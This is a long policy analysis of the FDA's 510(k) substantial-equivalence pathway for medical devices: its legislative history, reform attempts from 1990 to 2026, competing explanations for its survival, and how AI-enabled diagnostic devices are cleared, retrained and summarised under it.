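Pressure from Congress may have affected reviews before the law changed. According to GAO, the FDA found about 90% of filings equivalent each year from 1977 to 1981. The share fell to around 85% over the next few years, while Congress held critical hearings. Refusals stayed at about 2% throughout, but withdrawn and deleted filings rose from 7% in 1977 to almost 11% in 1986. Reviewers may have asked harder questions that some companies chose not to answer.

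In the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, Congress enacted the statutory definition GAO had asked for, but it used the FDA's own definition, so the strict reading lost whatever legal force it had. Of the options the Office of Technology Assessment had listed, the closest to what Congress did was changing the law to match existing practice.

GAO also proposed comparing new devices with newer predicates. Its summary asked Congress to require a comparison with a currently marketed device, although its covering letter mentioned only permitting one. Congress permitted the comparison but did not require it. Suppose a catheter from before 1976 irritates 5 patients in 100, current models irritate 1 in 100, and a new model irritates 4. If the law required a comparison with current models, the FDA could refuse the new one. Under the 1990 Act, the company can cite the old catheter and pass, as long as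 the old one is still a lawful predicate.

The Act therefore made the comparison permanent, though it strengthened the review by ending clearance by default and letting reviewers ask for clinical data. It also removed any doubt that Congress meant to let most modified devices avoid full approval. After the Act passed, GAO (1992) still reported serious limitations in the FDA's review of devices and questioned whether it could protect the public from unsafe ones.

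### Lighter review, 1993 to 1997

In the 1990s, critics of the FDA wanted it to examine risky devices more closely and spend less time on trivial ones. Medtech Insight's *Abbreviated 510(k) Review for Minor Device Changes Sought by House Panel* (1993) describes a House subcommittee report that made both demands. The subcommittee wanted to separate low-risk manufacturing changes, which the FDA could handle through a short supplement or a factory inspection, from high-risk or critical new devices, which needed "closer scientific scrutiny". It also wanted the FDA to move a number of devices into Class I and exempt some of them from filing. The same volume reprinted an internal FDA review that, according to O'Reilly, included FDA veteran Robert Temple's criticism of the limits of 510(k) review.

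Congress responded mainly to arguments for lighter review. The Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 brought the exemptions and the limits on reviewers' questions, including the "least burdensome" rule. None of the Act's changes to the pathway that the Institute of Medicine lists increased scrutiny of riskier devices.

The legal definition of equivalence stayed the same in 1997, but reviewers lost some of their ways to look beyond the comparison. The exemptions did help, because reviewers no longer had to spend time on simple products. The Institute of Medicine concluded that legislative and administrative changes since 1976 had kept the 510(k) route much less burdensome than premarket approval, which encouraged companies to prefer it.

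Congress tended to control the FDA through detailed instructions. The 1976 amendments more than doubled the length of the food and drug statute, and the Institute of Medicine says later amendments added far more text than they removed. Paul Rogers, who led the 1976 law through the House, said in 1981 that Congress had written it in detail to leave the agency less discretion. O'Reilly quotes him as not wanting officials to go off on "bureaucratic binges". The 1997 limits on reviewers' questions fit that approach.

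### The 2011 proposal to replace the test

The most direct challenge to the test came from a review the FDA commissioned. According to the National Law Review (2011), the agency's device center began reassessing the pathway in September 2009, after concerns inside and outside the FDA. Two internal committees published proposals in August 2010. The center also asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent adviser on health policy, whether the pathway protected patients optimally and promoted innovation in support of public health, and, if not, what changes in law, regulation or administration would help.

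The FDA described the 510(k) pathway as a way to give consumers safe and effective devices and to promote innovation. The Institute of Medicine's committee thought those goals laudable but found that Congress had not built them into the program. Congress had set up the program to sort new devices into classes by their similarity to old ones.

That finding is the basis for the committee's main conclusion, that the FDA could not turn the process into a safety evaluation while the standard was equivalence to "any previously cleared device". If a chain began with a device that nobody had assessed, reviewers could make every comparison correctly and still not show that the last device was safe. Better reviewing would not help, because the problem lay in the statute.

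The FDA's data systems made this worse because they could not trace the history of earlier clearances. Staff therefore had no systematic way to find unsafe devices that companies could still cite as predicates.

The committee saw no public-health crisis, and it was wary of the evidence on both sides. Defenders of the pathway cited the low number of Class I recalls, while consumer groups cited press reports of particular failures. The committee said recall counts were a poor measure of safety and press reports did not necessarily represent the whole program. It based its argument for a new standard on what a clearance can establish, so recall data could not settle the matter. But without a crisis, Congress had less reason to act quickly.

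The committee said that the information needed to judge the pathway's effect on innovation did not exist. It defined innovation as improving the quality or efficiency of health care, or access to it, so it rejected studies that measured innovation by speed to market. Several assessments had blamed the FDA's unpredictable handling of filings, rather than the pathway itself, for discouraging investment. The committee recommended a proper study of how the rules for Class II devices affected innovation.

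### What the committee wanted instead

The Institute of Medicine's committee advised the FDA not to invest further in the 510(k) process and proposed no specific repairs. It wanted a new system for Class II devices that would provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness before and after sale. It said nobody yet knew enough to design one, so the FDA should gather the information first and Congress should legislate once there was enough.

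The committee suggested that the FDA start by piloting De Novo classification to see whether it could replace the 510(k) process for Class II devices. The agency might clear some devices on condition that manufacturers follow patients in a registry or a later study. Comparison with an existing device could still count as evidence, but it would no longer be the standard. The committee noted that other countries with strong device markets did not use substantial equivalence as their standard.

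The committee also recommended a comprehensive plan for collecting and acting on data about devices after sale, a review of the FDA's powers over devices already on the market, a program to track the agency's decisions, and procedures for checking software. It urged the agency to finish dealing with the old Class III devices.

This advice was hard to act on. The committee wanted to move away from the 510(k) process "as soon as reasonably possible", but it set no date, did not define how much information would be enough, and gave Congress no replacement to vote on. It left the job of gathering information to an agency it described as short of money, at a time when user fees could pay only for premarket work. The drafters of the 1976 law had also left a better system for later, without a deadline or secure funds.

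On 29 July 2011, the day the report came out, Jeffrey Shuren, who headed the FDA's device center, said that the process "should not be eliminated", although the agency was open to other ways of improving it. FDAnews' *IOM* (2011) reported that industry also disagreed with the Institute. Two committee members defended the proposal in the New England Journal of Medicine on 10 August, arguing for a forward-looking system rather than one focused on past products. The National Law Review did not expect the FDA or Congress to adopt the proposal. The advice on monitoring devices after sale had better prospects, because the FDA already agreed that this part of its work needed reform.

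The FDA continued with its own plan. In January 2011 it had announced 25 actions. It would carry out 18 of them itself, mostly through guidance, training and changes in procedure. It sent the other seven, which had worried manufacturers and others the most, to the Institute for comment:

- require studies after sale as a condition of clearing certain devices
- define when the FDA may rescind a clearance
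- clarify when a device should no longer serve as a predicate
- define a "Class IIb" of devices that would typically need clinical or manufacturing information
- merge "indications for use" and "intended use" into one term
- seek authority to consider uses that are not on the label
- have each company keep one unit of its device available for the FDA to examine.

The proposals that the FDA referred to the Institute of Medicine committee in 2011 arrived too late in its work for it to study them fully. Several would have made the comparison test stricter without replacing it. But Congress has never added the proposed Class IIb, and a device that its manufacturer voluntarily recalled can still serve as a predicate.

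### What Congress did in 2012

O'Reilly says that the FDA put the Institute's recommendations into a guidance document, that the industry lobbied hard against it, and that in 2012 Congress ordered the FDA to withdraw the document. According to him, Congress also barred the FDA from using the Institute's views in any decision on devices. His footnote gives only a section number.

The *Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act* became law on 9 July 2012, mainly to renew and create user fees. In *What Is the Device Industry Getting for Its Money?* (2012), the law firm Morgan Lewis explains that section 604 required the FDA to withdraw a draft guidance, a step it calls unusual. The draft covered when a manufacturer must file a new 510(k) notification after changing a device that the FDA has already cleared.

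That draft could not have carried out the Institute's advice. The FDA announced it in the notice *Draft Guidance for Industry and Food and Drug Administration Staff* (2011) on 27 July 2011, two days before the Institute published its report. The draft came from the FDA's own reform plan of August 2010, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on 510(k) Device Modifications* (2011). The Institute also recommended no specific changes to the 510(k) process that the FDA could have put into guidance. O'Reilly seems to have confused two documents that appeared in the same week.

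The FDA thought that companies were filing only for changes that did significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and not for changes that could. The industry association AdvaMed surveyed its members and estimated that the draft would increase 510(k) filings by 300% to 500%, from about 4,000 a year to between 16,000 and 24,000. The estimate came from an opponent of the draft, but even a much smaller increase would have strained the FDA's reviewers. *CDRH Plans To Redraft Maligned 510(k) Modifications Proposal*, from the trade news service Citeline, reported that Shuren said the center had not meant to force more filings and planned to issue a revised draft.

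Congress told the FDA to return to its 1997 guidance and to report back before issuing another draft. The agency did not replace the 1997 guidance until 2017. This episode supports O'Reilly's point about the political power of device makers, since Congress stepped in while the new document was still a draft.

The 2012 provision affected how often a changed device must undergo the comparison test, but left the test itself unchanged. This matters for predicate creep because a manufacturer can make a series of changes without filing if it judges each one too small to need a new notification. Elsewhere in the Act, Congress tightened the "least burdensome" rule and let companies apply directly for De Novo classification. Direct application made the Institute's preferred model easier to use, but only for devices without a predicate.

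### The FDA's proposals of 2018 and 2019

In late November 2018, Shuren and the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, announced plans to modernize the pathway. They said that almost a fifth of cleared devices relied on a predicate more than ten years old. The FDA could not forbid the use of older predicates, so it considered publishing the names of devices cleared against them to encourage companies to choose newer ones.

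Mark McCarty (2018), a trade journalist, argued in *Substantial equivalence revisited* that the FDA had no legal basis for many of the proposals and could not abandon substantial equivalence without Congress. He thought the Republican Senate and the White House would refuse. Many observers linked the announcement to the Implant Files, a newly published investigation of harmful implants by an international group of journalists. McCarty called that link speculative, though he saw some truth in it.

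The focus on age also had a weak basis in safety data, since Everhart's team later linked older predicates to slightly fewer recalls. The FDA asked for public comment on the plan but does not seem to have published the list.

The agency did complete another part of the plan. In 2019 it opened the Safety and Performance Based Pathway, an optional version of the 510(k) process for device types it understands well. The FDA publishes test methods and minimum results for each type covered. A company still has to identify a predicate and show that its device has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. It can then show that the device meets the published criteria instead of testing it side by side with the predicate.

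The FDA could do this without a new law because it sets the criteria to match the performance of devices already on the market. Under its reasoning, a device that meets them is as safe and effective as a lawfully marketed one. Shuren expected the new approach to become the "pathway of choice" for many companies, according to Citeline's *A No-Predicate 510(k) Future?*. That seems unlikely so far. The FDA has written criteria for only a small number of device types, including ordinary urinary catheters and metal bone screws, so most products can't use the route.

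For products that can use the route, a fixed criterion prevents some predicate creep. If the FDA allows no more than 2% of samples to fail a strength test, the tenth device in a chain has to meet the same limit as the first. The criterion does nothing about faults that the tests don't cover. The route resembles the performance standards that Congress planned for Class II in 1976, except that it is voluntary.

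### The 2023 drafts and the fiftieth anniversary

In September 2023 the FDA issued three draft guidance documents. The first advised companies to prefer predicates that were tested with well-established methods and that perform at least as well as expected. It also advised them to avoid devices with unresolved safety problems in design or use, or with recalls due to a design fault. The second explained when the FDA would expect clinical data in a 510(k) filing, and the third set out the evidence it wanted for implants.

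This approach was more promising than the 2018 one because it was based on a predicate's safety record rather than its age. It also returned to a question the FDA had sent to the Institute in 2011, about when a device should stop serving as a predicate. But the draft was only advisory, so companies could still cite recalled devices. The drafts on clinical data and implants might have affected reviews more, since reviewers can already ask for data that bear on equivalence.

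Guidance does not bind companies even when it is final, and a draft has less weight. It is unclear whether the FDA has finalized any of the three drafts. Michelle Tarver, who now heads the device center, does not mention them in *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments* (Tarver, 2026), her statement for the law's anniversary in May 2026. She calls premarket approval and the 510(k) process central to the FDA's work today and says the basic structure of the 1976 law "has served the nation well for five decades".

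Tarver credited the law with bringing tens of thousands of devices to market and described later amendments as proof that the system could evolve. She did not discuss the Institute's advice to replace the comparison test or the 2018 plan to move companies away from old predicates. An anniversary message is unlikely to include self-criticism, so the omission does not prove that the FDA has given up on reform. But the agency had said publicly in 2018 that the pathway needed modernizing, and Tarver announced no plan to change it.

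## Why the pathway lasted

Congress kept the comparison test each time it amended the device law, and the FDA has announced no plan to replace it. Explanations differ mainly in who is held responsible: an agency short of reviewers, a Congress that renews user fees every five years, companies that plan around past clearances, or an organized industry. The pathway's defenders think it stayed because it suits the devices it covers. More than one explanation can be true, but they apply to different periods and people, so the dates help to sort them.

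### How many reviewers full approval would need

The best-known figures on review time appear in Medtronic v. Lohr, a 1996 Supreme Court case about a pacemaker lead. The Court reported that FDA staff spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) notification and 1,200 hours on an application for premarket approval. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, went on to cite both figures, and the Justice Department repeated the 1,200 hours in a later device case.

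The figures are historical and are weak evidence about review today. In *Federal Courts Erroneously Continue to Claim that FDA Only Spends 20 Hours*, Shapiro (2015) traced the 20-hour figure to an FDA official's 1987 testimony to Congress. He filed a records request for anything newer, and the FDA replied that it had no such documents. In his 2014 article, Shapiro calls the number "mythical" because a filing can now run to thousands of pages and reviewers work through a 25-page checklist to decide whether to accept it.

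These figures still give a rough idea of how many more reviewers a switch would have required. The FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year. At 20 hours each, those notifications take 60,000 hours, or 33 reviewers working 1,800 hours a year. At 1,200 hours each, the same devices take 3.6 million hours, or 2,000 reviewers. Moving them all to full review would require about 1,970 more people. For comparison, HEW's 1976 plan called for 1,428 positions in the entire device program by 1979.

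The table shows how far the estimate moves under other assumptions. Only the first row uses the Court's figures, and the others are invented.

| Assumption | Devices in full review | Hours per notification | Hours per full review | Extra reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical averages | 3,000 | 20 | 1,200 | 1,970 |
| Notifications take five times as long | 3,000 | 100 | 1,200 | 1,830 |
| Notifications take five times as long, full review half as long | 3,000 | 100 | 600 | 830 |
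| Historical averages, but half the makers drop out | 1,500 | 20 | 1,200 | 970 |

None of the rows counts factory inspections or advisory panels, so the real cost would be higher. The FDA estimated that in fiscal 2005 an approval application cost 48 times as much to review as a notification, which is close to the Court's ratio of 60.

Workload explains well why the pathway lasted in its early years, when every refusal made more work for a short-staffed agency. In a paper for the Institute of Medicine's 2010 workshop, Larry Kessler and Philip Phillips wrote that the FDA lacked the resources to handle any appreciable shift toward premarket approval.

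Instead of full approval, the Institute's 2011 committee wanted something closer to De Novo classification. The FDA's current target for a De Novo decision is 150 days of its own time, compared with 90 for a notification and 180 for most approval applications. These targets don't measure hours of labor, but requiring De Novo review for every Class II device would probably still take considerable work.

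Congress also decides the FDA's staffing. It heard repeated warnings that the agency was short of funds, and when it finally found a new source of money in 2002, it spent that money on review under the existing test.

### Fees that come up for renewal every five years

Device makers pay the FDA an annual fee for each registered establishment and further fees with 510(k) notifications, approval applications and certain other filings. Congress attached two conditions to these fees, according to the Institute of Medicine's 2011 report. Congress must keep spending a minimum amount of tax money on device review, so that fees add to public funding rather than replace it, and the FDA must meet performance goals. The program lapses after five years unless Congress renews it.

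To keep up the tax-funded share of review, the FDA had moved resources away from activities that had no fees or fee-related goals, and the Institute worried about the effect on those activities. Failure to meet either condition could have caused a "catastrophic disruption" of all review. An agency in that position has little reason to propose a slower and more expensive test.

User fees began 26 years after the pathway did, so they can't explain why it survived until then. They do help explain why extra money didn't lead to a different test. The FDA's goals measure how quickly it makes decisions under the current test, and a more thorough review would make those goals harder to meet. Individual reviewers are under less pressure than it seems, because the 90-day clock stops when they ask for more data.

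Every five years the FDA and the industry negotiate a letter setting goals for review times, staffing and advice to companies, and Congress then considers renewing the fee law. The letter can't change the definition of substantial equivalence, which is in the statute. But members of Congress can add other device provisions to the renewal bill, which Congress has a strong reason to pass because the fees would otherwise stop. In 2012 they added one that made the FDA withdraw its draft on modified devices. Reformers therefore have a regular opportunity to seek a change to the test, but Congress has renewed the fees four times without changing it.

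The next renewal of the user fee law is under way. In July 2026 the FDA published a draft letter for fiscal years 2028 to 2032, which came out of months of negotiation with industry (Al-Faruque, 2026, *MDUFA VI*). According to the FDA's fact sheet, *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, the agency negotiated with representatives of the regulated industry, which pays the fees, but only consulted others, including patient and consumer groups. The FDA's parent department must send Congress the final recommendations by 15 January 2027, and the current law expires on 30 September 2027.

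The draft does not change the main review targets, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The FDA would still aim to decide 95% of notifications within 90 days. RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency* reports that officials said at an August meeting that they wanted more consistent reviews, not shorter ones. The consultancy Exponent (2026) also concluded that the draft largely keeps the existing framework.

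Most of the changes concern service and money:

- Companies could ask focused follow-up questions before filing and get written answers within 45 days.
- FDA staff would receive training in explaining clearly what is wrong with a filing, and the agency would survey companies about the letters they receive.
- The FDA would cut registration fees when its reserves exceed 15 weeks of operating costs, and raise them when reserves fall below eight weeks.
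- Filing fees would probably fall in fiscal 2028, while foreign manufacturers would pay a larger share, according to Medmarc's *FDA Releases Draft for Sixth Device User Fee Agreement*.

The draft also limits spending on "real-world evidence", meaning data from ordinary medical care, to uses that support review before sale. The Institute criticized this imbalance in 2011. Better data on how devices perform after sale would help both sides of the argument about the pathway, but the fees would not pay to collect it for that purpose.

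Industry groups broadly support the draft and worry mainly about whether the FDA has enough staff, according to *Stakeholders Generally Back Draft MDUFA VI Letter Despite Concerns*, from MichBio, a Michigan industry association. The FDA cut jobs in 2025, and RAPS's *Tarver* reports that device officials are now focusing on hiring. None of these accounts describes a campaign to use this renewal to replace the comparison test.

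### Clearances as binding precedents

A company can learn from the FDA's past clearances which features the agency has reviewed and what data it asked for. Shapiro thinks this predictability depends on the FDA being bound by its earlier decisions. If the FDA could set them aside at will, a company might spend years on a device and then find that the agency wanted data the company could not supply, or had put the device in Class III, where it would not be worth selling.

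Investors also rely on clearance decisions. Kessler and Phillips describe clearance as commercially valuable and often a sign of an investment opportunity, even when the cleared product is only a base for a more attractive one. Some cleared devices never go on sale. Replacing the 510(k) test would reduce the value of these clearances and of what companies and their advisers have learned about obtaining them.

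Precedent also makes it hard to raise the standard. Kessler and Phillips give the example of electromagnetic interference, which can make one device disrupt another nearby. When doctors and regulators recognized the hazard, the FDA at first demanded difficult tests from manufacturers of new devices, while older products stayed on sale without them. This delayed new products and kept older designs in hospitals longer. Manufacturers also resented having to do tests that their competitors might never have done. A requirement on every manufacturer of a device type would have avoided these problems, but the FDA wrote very few such standards.

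The FDA's ability to undo a clearance narrowed in 2014, when a federal appeals court held in Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell that the agency could not rescind a clearance just because it had come to think the decision was wrong. The agency had to use the statutory procedure for changing a device's class instead.

Precedents bind the FDA but not Congress, which could require companies to stop citing older predicates after a certain date. They also did not stop the FDA from moving mesh for prolapse into Class III after clearing many such products. Precedents are a better explanation for the agency's caution than for the lack of legislation.

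Companies that have paid for approval, like those that use the 510(k) pathway, have had reason to protect the existing rules. Kessler and Phillips found that companies with approved devices resist having them moved to a lower class, because the cost of approval keeps competitors out. Legal barriers help them, since the FDA generally can't use one company's approval data to move a device type to a lower class or to review a rival's product.

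### Device makers, patients and lawsuits

The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. Device regulation fits that pattern, because manufacturers save a lot of money when a device needs only a notification instead of approval. In a 1995 decision, the Eleventh Circuit cited costs of $50 to $2,000 per device for a notification and $111,000 to $828,000 for approval, though the figures may be older than the decision.

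A patient's stake in the review process is harder to see. Someone who needs a hip implant or a catheter seldom knows how the product reached the market, and stricter review might reduce a risk that was already small. Patients mostly organize after an injury, as women with pelvic mesh did, while manufacturers have staff who follow draft policies.

The industry's influence is clearest when it had a specific proposal to oppose, as in 2012. But manufacturers did not always win. In 1990, for example, Congress tightened the process by ending clearance by default. Lobbying may have been unnecessary in 2011, when the FDA also opposed scrapping the process. When the regulator and the companies want the same thing, the outcome does not show which of them mattered more. Lobbying spending would not show this either, because companies also spend money supporting decisions that Congress would have made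 anyway.

The right to sue complicates the explanation of why the pathway lasted. In Lohr, the Supreme Court held that the 1976 law did not block state lawsuits over the design and labeling of a device cleared through 510(k). According to the Los Angeles Times (1996), Justice Stevens wrote that Congress could have blocked all damage suits against device makers but had not. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains that clearance imposes no federal requirements specific to the device, so state law has nothing to conflict with.

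Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) reached the opposite result for approved devices. A balloon catheter had burst during a procedure to open a patient's artery. The Court held, eight to one, that federal law barred claims such as negligent design or testing because the FDA had approved the device. The bar covers state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*. The Court kept the distinction from Lohr, and the law firm Gibson Dunn (2008) quotes its description of the 510(k) process as "focused on equivalence, not safety".

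Approval therefore gives manufacturers legal protection that clearance does not. If companies had valued that protection more than the savings from clearance, they would have had a reason to support stricter review after 2008. But in 2012 they fought against having to file more notifications, which suggests that they valued the savings at least as much.

Lawsuits partly make up for the limited review. People injured by a cleared hip or mesh can seek compensation, which gives manufacturers a reason to be careful. This may have reduced the pressure for a stricter test, though the effect is hard to measure. If clearance became a finding that the device itself was safe, manufacturers could argue that it should block lawsuits, as approval does. Consumer advocates would then have to weigh better review before sale against a weaker right to sue afterward.

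Shapiro's view that clearance already evaluates safety could support the same argument in court, although his article expressly does not address lawsuits. The liability rules can't explain why the pathway survived before 1996, but they gave both sides another reason to hesitate afterward.

### Shapiro's case that comparison works

Shapiro argues that the pathway needed less fixing than critics claim, whereas most explanations of its survival treat it as a problem that someone failed to fix. The FDA regulates an enormous variety of products, with 6,376 product codes in May 2014. He thinks written standards suit these products badly because the standards start to go out of date as soon as a committee adopts them and tend to require only the least that everyone can accept. Under the comparison test, each clearance gives the next reviewer a newer device to compare against, and nobody has to rewrite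 a rule.

He also thinks reviewers should study the difference between two devices. The safety of most moderate-risk devices can be divided into parts, such as strength, sterility, electrical safety and the body's reaction to the material. If a manufacturer changes only the coating on a knee implant, reviewers can concentrate on the coating, since repeating every other test would cost money and yield little information.

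Full approval lacks these advantages. Without an existing device for comparison, the manufacturer and the FDA must first agree on what result is good enough, and Shapiro says this often takes up a significant part of the review. The law also stops the agency from relying on an earlier applicant's data without permission, so each company has to prove its device from scratch. That may be justified for a heart valve, but Shapiro doesn't think it is for a hemodialysis machine or a vascular graft, which are in Class II.

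Finally, Shapiro notes that the Institute's committee found no public health crisis, and that the device types on sale in 1976 had been in use for another 38 years when he wrote. FDA staff spent decades turning a vague transitional provision into a workable system, and he expects that replacing it would take decades more, with uncertain results. On this account, Congress made the comparison permanent in 1990 because the system worked.

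One case in Kessler and Phillips supports him. In November 2005 the FDA refused to clear an absorbable suture made from a material produced by genetically engineered cells. The company, Tepha, asked for De Novo classification, and the FDA granted it in February 2007 with special controls. When Tepha later submitted a 510(k) notification for a surgical mesh made of the same material, the suture was cited to support the material, and the FDA used what it had learned from its earlier close review.

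The argument is weaker when the parts of a device affect one another, which was the worry about the ASR hip. Shapiro also assumes that the FDA and doctors would notice a crisis. But records of devices after sale are poor, and the warning about the ASR came from Australia's joint registry.

Shapiro represents regulated companies, but he doesn't defend everything about the process. He wants the FDA to publish reviewers' reasoning for every clearance. By 2014 the office that reviewed diagnostic tests and imaging devices had been publishing this reasoning for ten years, but the larger office that reviewed everything else still didn't.

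### Lock-in or good fit

A rule can also last because people have built so much around it that changing it becomes harder each year. Political scientists call this path dependence. Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that political institutions are especially prone to it, because people learn the existing rules, invest in them and expect others to keep following them. A rule may therefore survive even if a better alternative was available at the start. Reviewers' expertise, companies' stock of predicates and investors' expectations all fit his description.

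Jacob Hacker, writing in 2004 about American social programs, described a related idea called policy drift, in which a rule can stay the same on paper while its effects change because circumstances have changed. Opponents of reform can then succeed by blocking an update, without repealing anything.

Surgical mesh shows how this can happen with devices. The FDA put mesh in Class II on the advice of three panels, which were considering screens that reinforced soft tissue or bone. Over the next 34 years it cleared 547 filings for mesh, according to Kessler and Phillips. The filings covered uses in nearly every medical specialty, and some of the products were made of new absorbable materials. Mesh stayed in Class II despite these changes, and the FDA did not make a performance standard for it a priority.

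The pathway drifted, but the FDA also began asking for more performance data, partly to make up for the standards it never wrote. In the 1970s, a filing could be a short description of the new device and the existing one it was compared with.

The pathway's survival can't show whether it is locked in or a good fit, because it would have lasted either way. Other observations could distinguish the two explanations.

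| Observation | Expected if locked in | Expected if a good fit |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators starting without a history of 510(k) clearances | They choose another test | Many choose comparison |
| Devices that outgrow their type | They stay on the easy route | Reviewers move them off it promptly |
| Support for the test | Mostly from people who have invested in it | Also from independent reviewers |
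| Injuries from similar devices with well-studied and unstudied predicates | More with unstudied predicates | About the same |

The evidence leans toward lock-in as an explanation for why the pathway lasted. European rules require each product to meet a set of "essential principles" on its own, whatever else is on sale. In 1992, regulators and trade groups from five markets, including the United States, set up a task force to bring device rules closer together, and it adapted those principles rather than the comparison test. Kessler and Phillips point out a drawback of the European approach, which is that it makes little use of what regulators learned from earlier products. They add that when Europe had problems with a few artificial joints, it had to reclassify them all together, while the FDA could have acted device by device. Europe's choice shows that another system can work, but it does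 not show that patients there are safer.

The FDA has a mixed record on devices that no longer fit their original type. In the mid-1980s manufacturers developed machines that break up kidney stones with shock waves from outside the body. The FDA refused to treat them as equivalent to a steel-jawed instrument for crushing bladder stones, and it required clinical studies and approval. After published experience had accumulated, it moved the machines to Class II. A system that matched its review to the device would do this, but the FDA did not move prolapse mesh from Class II up to Class III until 2016.

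Support for the test comes mainly from manufacturers, their lawyers and the FDA, while the independent committee that studied it most closely wanted to replace it. This suggests that the test lasted because of lock-in, although people who use a system every day may know its merits better than outsiders.

The most informative evidence would be a comparison of injury rates between two groups of devices, but nobody seems to have made one. The first group descends from products that the FDA examined individually under De Novo classification, and the second from products that panels classified in the 1970s and 1980s without assessing them. Researchers would have to match devices by risk and complexity, since De Novo types tend to be newer, and know how many patients used each one. If the first group had a lower injury rate, the early decision to skip individual review would still be doing harm.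 If the rates were equal, Shapiro's explanation would be much harder to dismiss.

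## AI-enabled medical devices under the same test

Shapiro's case for comparison works best when reviewers can divide a device into parts and check only what changed, such as a new coating. Software that learns from data is hard to divide. To build a program that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, engineers collect thousands of images that doctors have labeled. A training process then adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the program's answers match the labels. Nobody picks the individual weights, so a reviewer cannot look at one and say what it does. The FDA still reviews most such programs, and the scanners that contain them, by comparing them with earlier devices.

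### Counting the FDA's list

The FDA publishes a list of authorized devices that use AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency says it finds the devices mainly by looking for AI terms in public documents, and that the list is not comprehensive. The update of 4 September 2026 brought the list to 1,614 entries, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The FDA authorized 42 of them before 2016 and 335 in 2025. For comparison, it clears about 3,000 devices of all kinds a year.

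Each entry has a submission number that shows its route to market. The table's first row comes from a study, summarized by IntuitionLabs, of the 691 listed devices with decisions up to July 2023. The second row is a count of the submission numbers for March to September 2025, from the version of the list that ended that September.

| Decisions | 510(k) clearance | De Novo | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|---|
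| 691, up to July 2023 | 668 (96.7%) | 20 (2.9%) | 3 (0.4%) |
| 200, March to September 2025 | 198 (99%) | 2 (1%) | 0 |

*Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim 2026), a law review article, reports that 96% of more than 1,200 devices went through the 510(k) pathway, so the share for all 1,614 entries is probably similar. Each entry is a filing, so the same product can appear more than once. Philips's EPIQ and Affiniti ultrasound systems, for example, appear five times between April and July 2025.

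### Matching a program with AI to one without

A device that uses AI can be equivalent to one that doesn't, because the test allows different technology. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Siemens program that removes the bones from CT images of the head and neck. The older version used conventional image processing. The new one uses deep learning, and the FDA cleared it with the older version as its predicate.

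The predicate is lawful and both versions have the same use, so the answer depends on whether the new technology raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. "Does the software remove bone without erasing anything else?" applies to both versions, and the company can answer it with test images. But "Does the software fail on patients unlike those it learned from?" applies only to the new version, since conventional image processing doesn't learn from patient data. As with the heated catheter, the device passes if the question is phrased broadly. The study of the 691 devices cites earlier work that traced about a third of cleared AI devices back to devices without AI.

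The legal definition of different technology doesn't mention weights or training data. If two companies each train a deep learning program to find collapsed lungs, using X-rays from different hospitals, the technology looks the same under that definition even though the programs share no weights or training images.

Wu and colleagues showed how much this can matter. They trained models of the same design to detect collapsed lungs, each using X-rays from only one of three sites: Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and the clinical center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested each model on images from all three. Each score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen X-ray with a collapsed lung as more suspicious than one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

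| Trained on X-rays from | Tested at Stanford | Tested at Beth Israel | Tested at NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.851 | 0.830 | 0.823 |
| Beth Israel | 0.799 | 0.879 | 0.782 |
| NIH | 0.727 | 0.645 | 0.848 |

The NIH model performs better than the Beth Israel model on NIH images but much worse on Beth Israel images, so whether one is "as safe and effective" as the other depends on the patients. A reviewer who compared only their designs would see no difference, so training data matter here much as materials do in a catheter.

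Software has an advantage over implants in a comparison test because a company can run two programs on the same stored images and compare every answer, which isn't possible with hip implants. It could even test its tenth version directly against its first, though a competitor may not have access to either. The quality of the results would still depend on the choice of images.

### What the public summaries disclose

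Outsiders can rarely check that choice. The FDA's public summaries omitted the study design for 323 of the 691 devices and the sample size for 368. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. Only 31 summaries described the patients' demographics. Six devices had data from a randomized trial, and three had reported patient outcomes, such as survival.

These gaps do not prove that the companies skipped the tests. The FDA says the summaries leave out most of the information an application may contain, and that every listed device has had "a focused review of the device's overall safety and effectiveness". That claim goes further than the Institute of Medicine's view of what a clearance establishes. It could be true of the AI devices if reviewers routinely demanded performance data, but the public record has too little information to confirm it. A hospital in Boston considering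 the NIH model often could not find out where the training images came from.

### Updates and recalls

A machine learning program can improve by training on new data, so one might expect manufacturers to retrain their devices often. Wu and colleagues looked for evidence of this in FDA filings up to July 2023. They grouped 567 authorizations into 416 distinct devices, and counted an update when the predicate a company cited was its own earlier AI device of the same type.

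The researchers found that 101 devices had at least one update, a median of 17 months after the previous authorization. Companies reported retraining on new data for only six devices, and for three of those they didn't say how much data they used. The most common change, in 55 devices, was a new task. For example, one program that found wrist fractures expanded to the ankle, the elbow and other parts of the body. The researchers suspect that companies gain more from selling new features than from improving the original model, and they also attribute the lack of retraining to the cost of data and of another FDA filing.

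The count of six is probably too low. Another 22 devices had changes to the model that the summaries did not explain, and some of those changes may have been retraining. The study would also miss any change that a company judged too minor to need a filing.

Retraining a model for a new hospital can also make it less accurate at its original one. When the team retrained each model on 5,000 images from a second hospital, its score there rose by 0.075 on average, but its score at the original hospital fell by 0.176. The Beth Israel model rose from 0.782 to 0.850 on NIH images and fell from 0.878 to 0.610 on its own. Mixing old and new images might have avoided much of the loss, so the experiment shows that careless retraining can cause such losses, not that all retraining does.

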